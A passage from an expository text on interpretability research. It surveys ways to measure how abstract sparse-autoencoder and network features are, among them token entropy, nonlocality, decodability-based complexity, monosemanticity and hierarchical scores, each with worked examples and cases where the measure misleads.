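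A negative result can be just as hard to interpret. When Ma and colleagues amplified three of their candidate reasoning features, accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and two of the three results were below that. Such a large drop suggests that amplifying the features disrupted the model's answers, and it gives little information about what the features represent.

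Steering is more informative when researchers check effects on which rival interpretations differ. Cheng and colleagues did this with two directions, which they calculated by subtracting one average activity from another instead of training an autoencoder. The commitment direction separates the model's last proposed answer, after which it stops, from its earlier proposals. The confidence direction separates high from low ratings when the model is asked to rate its confidence from 0 to 9.

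They then steered the model both ways along each direction and measured both the probability of a next word like "wait" or "but" and the model's stated confidence. The table shows the difference between the two extremes.

| Model | Direction | Probability of a backtracking word | Stated confidence (0–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Commitment | 0.556 | 1.08 |
| | Confidence | 0.585 | 4.72 |
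| Qwen 3 32B | Commitment | 0.641 | 1.22 |
| | Confidence | 0.645 | 4.29 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | Commitment | 0.814 | 0.56 |
| | Confidence | 0.744 | 6.09 |

The commitment and confidence directions are almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet they would look nearly interchangeable to someone who measured only the backtracking words. Each had an advantage on the measure it came from, so the important result is that the confidence direction did about as well as the commitment direction on backtracking, while the commitment direction had much less effect on stated confidence.

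This makes confidence a better interpretation of that direction than a preference for certain words. But the number is also just model output, and steering may make the model rely on the direction more heavily than it normally does. In the DeepSeek model, the position of unsteered activity along the confidence direction did not correlate with whether the model stopped at an answer.

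## Measuring abstractness from a feature's own activations

Testing a feature with edited photographs or paraphrases means preparing new inputs for it, and an autoencoder can have millions of features. Several groups have therefore tried to grade abstractness with a score computed automatically from ordinary text or images, without labels or specially written tests.

### How many tokens activate the feature

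The simplest of these numbers depends on how many different tokens a feature is active on. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, took each feature's top examples and added up its activation on every distinct token. Dividing each sum by the total gives the token's share $p_t$, and the token distribution entropy is

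$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits. If the activation is spread evenly over four tokens, the entropy is 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2 bits. If one token has 70% of the activation and three others have 10% each, the entropy is 0.7 × 0.51 + 3 × 0.1 × 3.32, or about 1.36 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally active tokens that would have the same entropy, which is about 2.6 for the uneven feature.

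Heap and colleagues don't present entropy as a direct measure of abstractness, and it would grade some features wrongly. For example, a feature for words beginning with S would have very high entropy because so many words begin with S, but it depends only on spelling.

The error can also go the other way. In layer 8 of the language model Pythia-6.9B, the published examples for one feature all contain the phrase "Economic Development", and nearly all the activation is on "Development". The feature's entropy on these examples is low, although it may well need the word "Economic" before it. The entropy depends on where the feature activates, but the text that caused the activation can be elsewhere.

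### Good labels from an untrained model

Heap and colleagues used the entropy in an experiment testing whether a high label score shows that a language model has learned something. They compared five versions of Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

| Version | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Trained | Used the model as released |
| Initial | Used the weights from before the first training step |
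| Randomised | Replaced all the weights with random numbers of the same average and spread |
| Randomised except embeddings | Did the same, but kept the trained vectors that represent tokens at the model's input and output |
| Noise control | Used the trained weights, but replaced each token with a new random vector every time it occurred |

Each layer studied had its own autoencoder, from which 100 features were sampled. Llama 3.1 70B labelled each feature and then judged whether marked tokens fitted the label.

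In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model overlapped with those for the untrained and randomised versions. Only the noise control was close to chance. The random versions did relatively worse in the smallest models, so the problem seems to grow with model size. This fits an earlier result from Anthropic's one-layer model, where label scores separated trained from random weights well. Trained and random versions were also similar on several measures of how accurately the autoencoder rebuilds the activity. Training the autoencoders for two of the smaller models on ten times as much text didn't change the pattern.

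The entropy did differ between the trained model and the random versions. It rose with depth in the trained model, so features in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens. It was generally lower in the random versions and did not rise in the same way.

The examples show that the random models' features respond to a particular token wherever it occurs. One feature in the initial version of Pythia-6.9B was active on "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. It did not separate coaches from shoes, a distinction that is useful in a trained model. Another feature, in layer 28 of a randomised version, was active on "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname "Dovlatov".

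It may seem odd that random weights preserve anything a person could label. Heap and colleagues offer a simple argument for one step of the calculation. Suppose the input $x$ is a crowded mixture of a few active features $z$, with some noise:

$$x = Dz + \varepsilon$$

Multiplying it by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The directions have changed from $D$ to $WD$, but the same few features are still active, so an autoencoder can search for them along the new directions. If $z$ records which token is present, a random layer passes that information on. This argument leaves out the non-linear steps in a real layer. In small simulations, random networks with such a step seemed to make their inputs sparser. The researchers do not settle whether random transformers mostly preserve structure or add it.

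*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) independently supports the first explanation. In an untrained Pythia-70m whose token vectors were independent random draws, regularities in how often tokens occur in the corpus were still visible in the model's activity. Training didn't make that activity any more predictable.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also reports high label scores for autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2, so the result isn't limited to Pythia. But those features did not reappear when the researchers retrained the autoencoder from a different random start. Retraining may therefore help to expose spurious features that have high label scores.

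### Token features first, concepts later

If random models have only token features, broader features should appear during training. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, looked for this by training a series of autoencoders on successive saved versions of a model. They started each autoencoder from the previous one so that they could follow the same numbered feature through training.

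In Pythia-410M, features for single tokens such as "century" were present from the start of training. Features for a wider idea, such as one active on both "authentication" and "getRole()", began as noise and took shape gradually. Features for different forms of a word, such as "arrive" and "arrives", often fell in between.

To measure this, Xu and colleagues took the 25 places in the text where a feature was most active at the end of training. For earlier versions of the model, they calculated how similar the model's activity was across those 25 places and subtracted the similarity between random places. Token features scored high from the first version, while concept features started lower and rose slowly.

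The high starting values result partly from the method. If all 25 places contain the word "century", they start with the same vector, so even an untrained model will represent them similarly. The slow rise for concept features is more informative because the method doesn't guarantee it.

### Why noise scores so high

The noise control had the highest entropy of all and is the clearest failure of the measure. Because the same word had a different random vector each time, no feature could respond consistently to a particular word, and activations were scattered over many tokens. Judged by entropy alone, these features would seem more abstract than those of the trained model.

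Features whose activations have no pattern can be identified by their low label scores, because a label can't predict such activations. In the random versions of the model, features with higher entropy also tended to have lower label scores. This link was weaker in the trained model, where some features had both high entropy and high label scores. These features were active on many different tokens, in a pattern that a short description could capture.

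This makes the combination much more useful than either number alone. It still doesn't prove that a feature responds to meaning, since a feature for "words beginning with S" would also have high entropy and a good label.

### How much of the passage matters

Lin and colleagues introduced feature nonlocality, which is also an entropy but measures where an activation comes from. It is based on how much the activation would change if each token in the passage changed slightly.

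The calculation starts by running a corpus through the model and finding the 32 places where a feature is most active. For each place, the program takes the 128 tokens up to and including the active one. It then works backwards through the model to find the gradient of the activation $z$ with respect to $x_t$, the vector for the token at position $t$. The squared length of the gradient is that token's influence:

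$$J_t = \left\lVert \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_t} \right\rVert^2, \qquad p_t = \frac{J_t}{\sum_s J_s}, \qquad H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

The feature's nonlocality is the average of $H$ over the 32 places. Suppose only four tokens matter in one passage, with influences of 8, 4, 2 and 2. Their shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so $H$ is 1.75 bits. With a window of 128 tokens, the highest possible value is 7 bits, which occurs when the feature depends equally on all of them.

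In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the feature for the name "Robert" scores about 1 bit, as it would if one token had 85% of the influence and six others shared the rest equally. A feature that is active where relative clauses begin scores 3.2 bits. The feature for expressions of uncertainty scores 5.0 bits, as it would if 32 tokens had equal influence.

Labels predict these values poorly. A feature labelled as phrases about quality, reliability or suitability sounds fairly abstract but scores 1.5 bits, hardly more than the "Robert" feature, while one labelled as mentions of competition and achievements scores 5.1 bits.

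The nonlocality of features rises through the first half of the network and then levels off, but the nonlocality of a layer's whole activity follows much the same curve. A feature in layer 20 may therefore score higher than one in layer 3 because everything in layer 20 draws on more of the passage, so it is safer to compare features within the same layer.

### Does the score belong to the feature?

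The themes of the BERT neurons changed with the probe corpus, and a measure of abstractness that did the same would be of little use. Lin and colleagues ranked 2,000 features by nonlocality separately on Wikipedia articles, mathematics word problems and Python code. For Gemma-2-2B, the rank correlations between corpora ranged from 0.71 to 0.92, which is high for such different kinds of text.

Other models did worse. The table shows the average correlation between corpora at three depths. Each feature's score is estimated from a limited number of passages, so even a perfectly stable measure wouldn't reach a correlation of 1. Splitting each feature's passages in half and comparing the halves gave an estimate of the highest value it could reach.

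| Model | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.88 (of 0.98) | 0.80 (of 0.95) | 0.72 (of 0.89) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.77 (of 0.96) | 0.71 (of 0.92) | 0.67 (of 0.89) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.61 (of 0.90) | 0.40 (of 0.76) | 0.44 (of 0.79) |

In the middle of Llama-3-8B, noise explains only part of the shortfall, so a feature's rank depends considerably on the text. The test also included only features that were active often enough in all three corpora, so it doesn't cover features that appear only in code, for example.

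### Agreement with the insertion and paraphrase tests

Lin and colleagues tested whether nonlocality is related to meaning by comparing it with their insertion and paraphrase results for the DeepSeek model. Inserted cue words activate token-driven features but hardly affect context-dependent ones. In a randomly chosen pair with one feature of each kind, the context-dependent feature has the higher nonlocality 73% to 84% of the time, depending on the layer and the autoencoder, compared with 50% expected by chance. This is good evidence of a link, because the insertion test and the gradient calculation have little in common.

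Even in the layer with the best separation, the averages were only 0.52 bits apart, with token-driven features at 4.19 bits and context-dependent ones at 4.71. Even this model's token-driven features score far above Gemma's "Robert" feature, so no single cut-off could divide surface features from abstract ones in both models.

Agreement with the paraphrase test was weaker. Features with higher nonlocality tended to keep more of their activation when a passage was reworded than when its tokens were shuffled, but the rank correlation was only 0.27, so nonlocality accounts for about 7% of the variation in the paraphrase ranking. This isn't surprising, because a feature can respond to a long stretch of text and still depend on its exact wording. For example, a feature for French might draw on every word in a paragraph, but translating the paragraph would switch it off.

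A feature can also be independent of wording and still score very low. For example, the activation of a feature that responded to a city's name in every language might depend on only one or two tokens each time. The gradient is also limited because it measures the effect of very small changes. When several words each make the same point clearly, a small change to any one of them may hardly affect the activation, so the gradient may be misleading about which words the feature uses.

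Nonlocality is also a poor basis for choosing which features to steer. When Lin and colleagues amplified the 20% of features with the highest nonlocality in the DeepSeek model, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 86.5% to 91.1%. Amplifying the lowest 20% gave 90.3%, and amplifying a random selection gave 90.1%, so most of the gain did not depend on nonlocality. In two other models, steering with either the highest or the lowest group did worse than no steering.

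### Two features with one label

The measure is most useful when features have similar labels. Lin and colleagues give the example of two features that both have a label about beauty. One is active on the word "beauty", so it needs only that token. The other is active when a passage describes a beautiful scene, and no single word determines its activation. An explainer shown the top examples could reasonably label both "beauty", but their nonlocality would be very different.

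Real features show the same spread. Gemma's feature for uncertainty scores about 5 bits. A program that compares labels by meaning finds three close neighbours, with labels about conditional statements, uncertainty or possible outcomes, but they score 3.4, 3.2 and 1.4 bits. The 1.4-bit feature could be a detector of one or two words such as "if", while the 5-bit feature depends on much more of the passage. Someone who searched for "uncertainty" and picked a feature by its label could end up with any of the four.

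Features with similar output directions tend to have more similar nonlocality, even when their labels seem unrelated. For example, one of the uncertainty feature's close neighbours by output direction has a label about medical procedures and their effectiveness, and has a nonlocality of 5.3 bits. It is an open question why output direction and context are related.

### Counting abstract features with a judge

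Nonlocality ranks features but has no natural cutoff, so it can't show how many are abstract. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead classified features by a blinded judgement of each one's strong examples. A feature counted as abstract if at least six of ten passages, all from different documents, shared a stable idea or function that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, could sufficiently explain.

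The test covered 1,000 random features from each of several autoencoders trained on the same layer of Qwen3.5-9B. In a standard autoencoder, 17.2% of the sampled features passed, compared with 34.8% in one trained on the average activity over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. Averaging makes features for individual words less useful to the autoencoder.

The total included every sampled feature, even any that were rarely active, so part of the difference may come from how many features each autoencoder actually uses. The judgement also relies on strong examples, which have their usual weaknesses. But a separate test supports the same conclusion. When Wang and colleagues removed typical cue words from passages in which a model backtracks, the chunk autoencoder still detected 66% of the passages, while two autoencoders trained on single tokens detected fewer than 5%.

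### How late a network can read a feature

An older approach for image models measures how much computation a feature needs. In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) studied 10,000 feature directions in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 image classifier, which they found with a method related to sparse autoencoders. For each feature $z$, they checked how well a simple linear calculation could predict its activation from each earlier layer.

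They use the term $\mathcal{V}$-information for what such a limited calculation can extract. An encrypted photograph contains the same information as the original, but a simple program can do nothing with it until someone decrypts it. In the same way, a photograph's pixels determine whether it shows whiskers, yet a linear calculation can't find them there. Writing $\mathcal{I}_\ell$ for how much of the feature it can extract at layer $\ell$, out of $n$ layers, the complexity is

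$$K = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} \mathcal{I}_\ell$$

Suppose a network has four layers and $\mathcal{I}$ runs from 0 to 1. A feature for blue sky might score 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.9, so its complexity is 0.1. A feature for whiskers might score 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, for a complexity of 0.7. A high value means the feature becomes readable in later layers.

The researchers grouped the features into 150 clusters and looked closely at 30. The simplest included sky, sea, lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks. Trademarks and parts of people came in the middle. Ears, curves, insect legs and whiskers were among the most complex. The researchers based these names on their own reading of synthesised images, and they describe this part of the study as exploratory.

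More systematic results support the idea that the measure reflects how the network builds a feature. Simple features mostly reached the end of the network through shortcuts that copy one layer's activity to the next, while complex features changed gradually across the layers. Complex features also tended to appear later in training, with a correlation of nearly 0.5.

However, it is odd to rank whiskers as the most abstract thing in a photograph, since anyone can see and touch them and they are more specific than "animal". Their complexity is high because thin, winding shapes are hard for the network, which has little to do with generality or distance from the senses.

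The linear calculation can also miss information present in another form, which would make a feature seem more complex than it is. A feature's complexity can also change. Fel and colleagues found that the features most important to the classifier became readable in earlier layers as training went on. By the end of training, the classifier relied more on simple features than on complex ones, which had not been true after the first pass through the training images.

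### When similar pictures mean one concept

The monosemanticity score comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025). A separate image model turns every image into a vector, and the similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The score is the average similarity over all pairs of images, with more weight for pairs in which both images activate the feature strongly. A later, normalised version is

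$$s = \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} a_i\, a_j\, \text{sim}(i,j)}{\sum_{i \neq j} a_i\, a_j}$$

where $a_i$ is the activation on image $i$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose two photographs of parrots have activations of 1 and a photograph of a ruler has 0.5. The parrots have a similarity of 0.8, and each has a similarity of 0.2 to the ruler. The weights for the three pairs are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so the score is (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5.

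The paper tested the original version against human judgement. In 1,000 questions, people saw the 16 top images for each of two units and chose the set that looked more coherent. The majority agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 55.7% when the two units' scores were within 0.1 of each other and 93.5% when they were 0.8 to 0.9 apart.

The score therefore matches people's impression of a set of pictures, at least when the difference is large. It is weaker evidence that a high-scoring feature represents one concept. Twenty nearly identical photographs of fireboats spraying water would get a very high score whether the feature responded to the boat or the spray.

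### When varied pictures mean a general one

The 2025 paper interprets a low score as a sign that a unit is polysemantic, like its example of a neuron that responds to both phones and rulers. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, instead interpret it as a sign of generality, reasoning that photographs of sport vary more than photographs of tennis rackets.

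They use it to check whether features form a sensible hierarchy. For a general feature $p$ (the parent) and a more specific feature $c$ (the child), the hierarchical abstractness score is

$$s_{ha}(p,c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s(p) < s(c) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If "tennis" has a monosemanticity score of 0.5 and "tennis racket" has 0.7, the pair scores 1. Averaging over all pairs gives a score for the hierarchy, and random pairs would average 0.5.

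To validate the measure, Grandien and colleagues applied it to ImageNet's official class hierarchy, treating class membership as an activation. The average was 0.94, so more general classes nearly always have more varied images.

That check used only ImageNet classes, which are all real categories, so it did not test features that respond to unrelated things. Suppose one feature is equally active on photographs of many bird species, which have an average similarity of 0.5. Another feature is active on equal numbers of photographs of parrots and billiard tables. Pairs of the same kind have a similarity of 0.8, and mixed pairs 0.2. In a large collection, about half the pairs are mixed, so the average is again 0.5. The two features get the same score, although only the first represents anything general.

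One feature in Grandien and colleagues' results is hard to grade for abstractness, even by eye. It came from an autoencoder trained on CLIP and was a parent of features for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. The researchers named it "pool" and suspect that CLIP groups these pictures because it learned from captions that use the same word. A person could call the feature polysemantic, since a swimming pool and a billiard table have almost nothing in common, or say that it represents the word "pool", but it would be strange to call it a more abstract concept than swimming.

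### How the autoencoders' hierarchies fared

Most autoencoders don't record which features belong together, so Grandien and colleagues inferred this from activations. They made one feature the parent of another if it was active on at least 90% of the images that activated the other, with stronger activations counting for more. They then removed very small groups and parents with too many children.

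A comparison of six designs on CLIP, DINOv2 and Google's Gemma 4 gave similar main results for all three models. A standard autoencoder did surprisingly well, even though it wasn't trained to produce any hierarchical structure. About a third of its features on CLIP fit into the hierarchy, parents were usually more general than their children, and children of the same parent resembled one another.

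The designs meant to encourage a hierarchy had mixed results. Of the two kinds of Matryoshka autoencoder, the one with nested sets of features scored near chance on abstractness. The other, which has to rebuild the activity with several numbers of active features, from a few to many, placed more than half its features in the hierarchy. It was the only design with a substantial number below the second level. One of its groups had "birds" at the top, chickens below, and roosters, hens and eggs below that. The group also included angels, probably because of their wings.

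Specificity increased most clearly from the first level to the second, and deeper levels were about equally specific. Some of the deeper features may repeat each other. About 1,700 of this autoencoder's features on CLIP shared a parent with a feature that was active on many of the same images. In each such pair, more than half of the images that activated either feature activated both.

Another design has the hierarchy built in, with 361 general parent features that each have 16 specific child features. Its abstractness score was close to zero, far below chance, because nearly every child scored as more abstract than its parent. The top images suggest that the child features were poor, and Grandien and colleagues also attribute the result to this. One parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, but the top images for one of its children had no recognisable theme. Images chosen at random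 are very varied, so a meaningless child scores as more general than a coherent parent. The low score did reveal a real fault, but the score alone doesn't show whether a feature is abstract or just incoherent.

The researchers also found a milder form of feature absorption. In many groups, the general parent feature weakened as its children became stronger, instead of switching off. The 90% rule had already excluded most pairs with ordinary absorption, so the hierarchies can't show how common that is.

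This milder form can mislead anyone who ranks images by activation. If a "tennis" feature weakens whenever the "tennis racket" feature is strong, the clearest pictures of rackets may drop out of the "tennis" feature's top examples. A reader could then conclude that the "tennis" feature responds to courts or players.

### Which sense each measure captures

The table matches each measure to the closest of the five meanings of abstractness and gives a case where the score would mislead. None of the measures captures how far a feature is from sensory experience, which still requires ratings of what the feature is thought to represent.

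| Measure | Closest sense of "abstract" | A misleading case |
|---|---|---|
| Token distribution entropy | Independence from surface form, but only from a single token | Noise, or a feature for words beginning with S, scores high |
| Feature nonlocality | Dependence on wide context | A feature for text in French scores high |
| Decodability-based complexity | Computation needed | A feature for whiskers scores high |
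| Monosemanticity score, when low | Generality | A feature for both phones and rulers scores low |
| Hierarchical abstractness score | Generality, compared with one other feature | A parent with no coherent theme passes as general |
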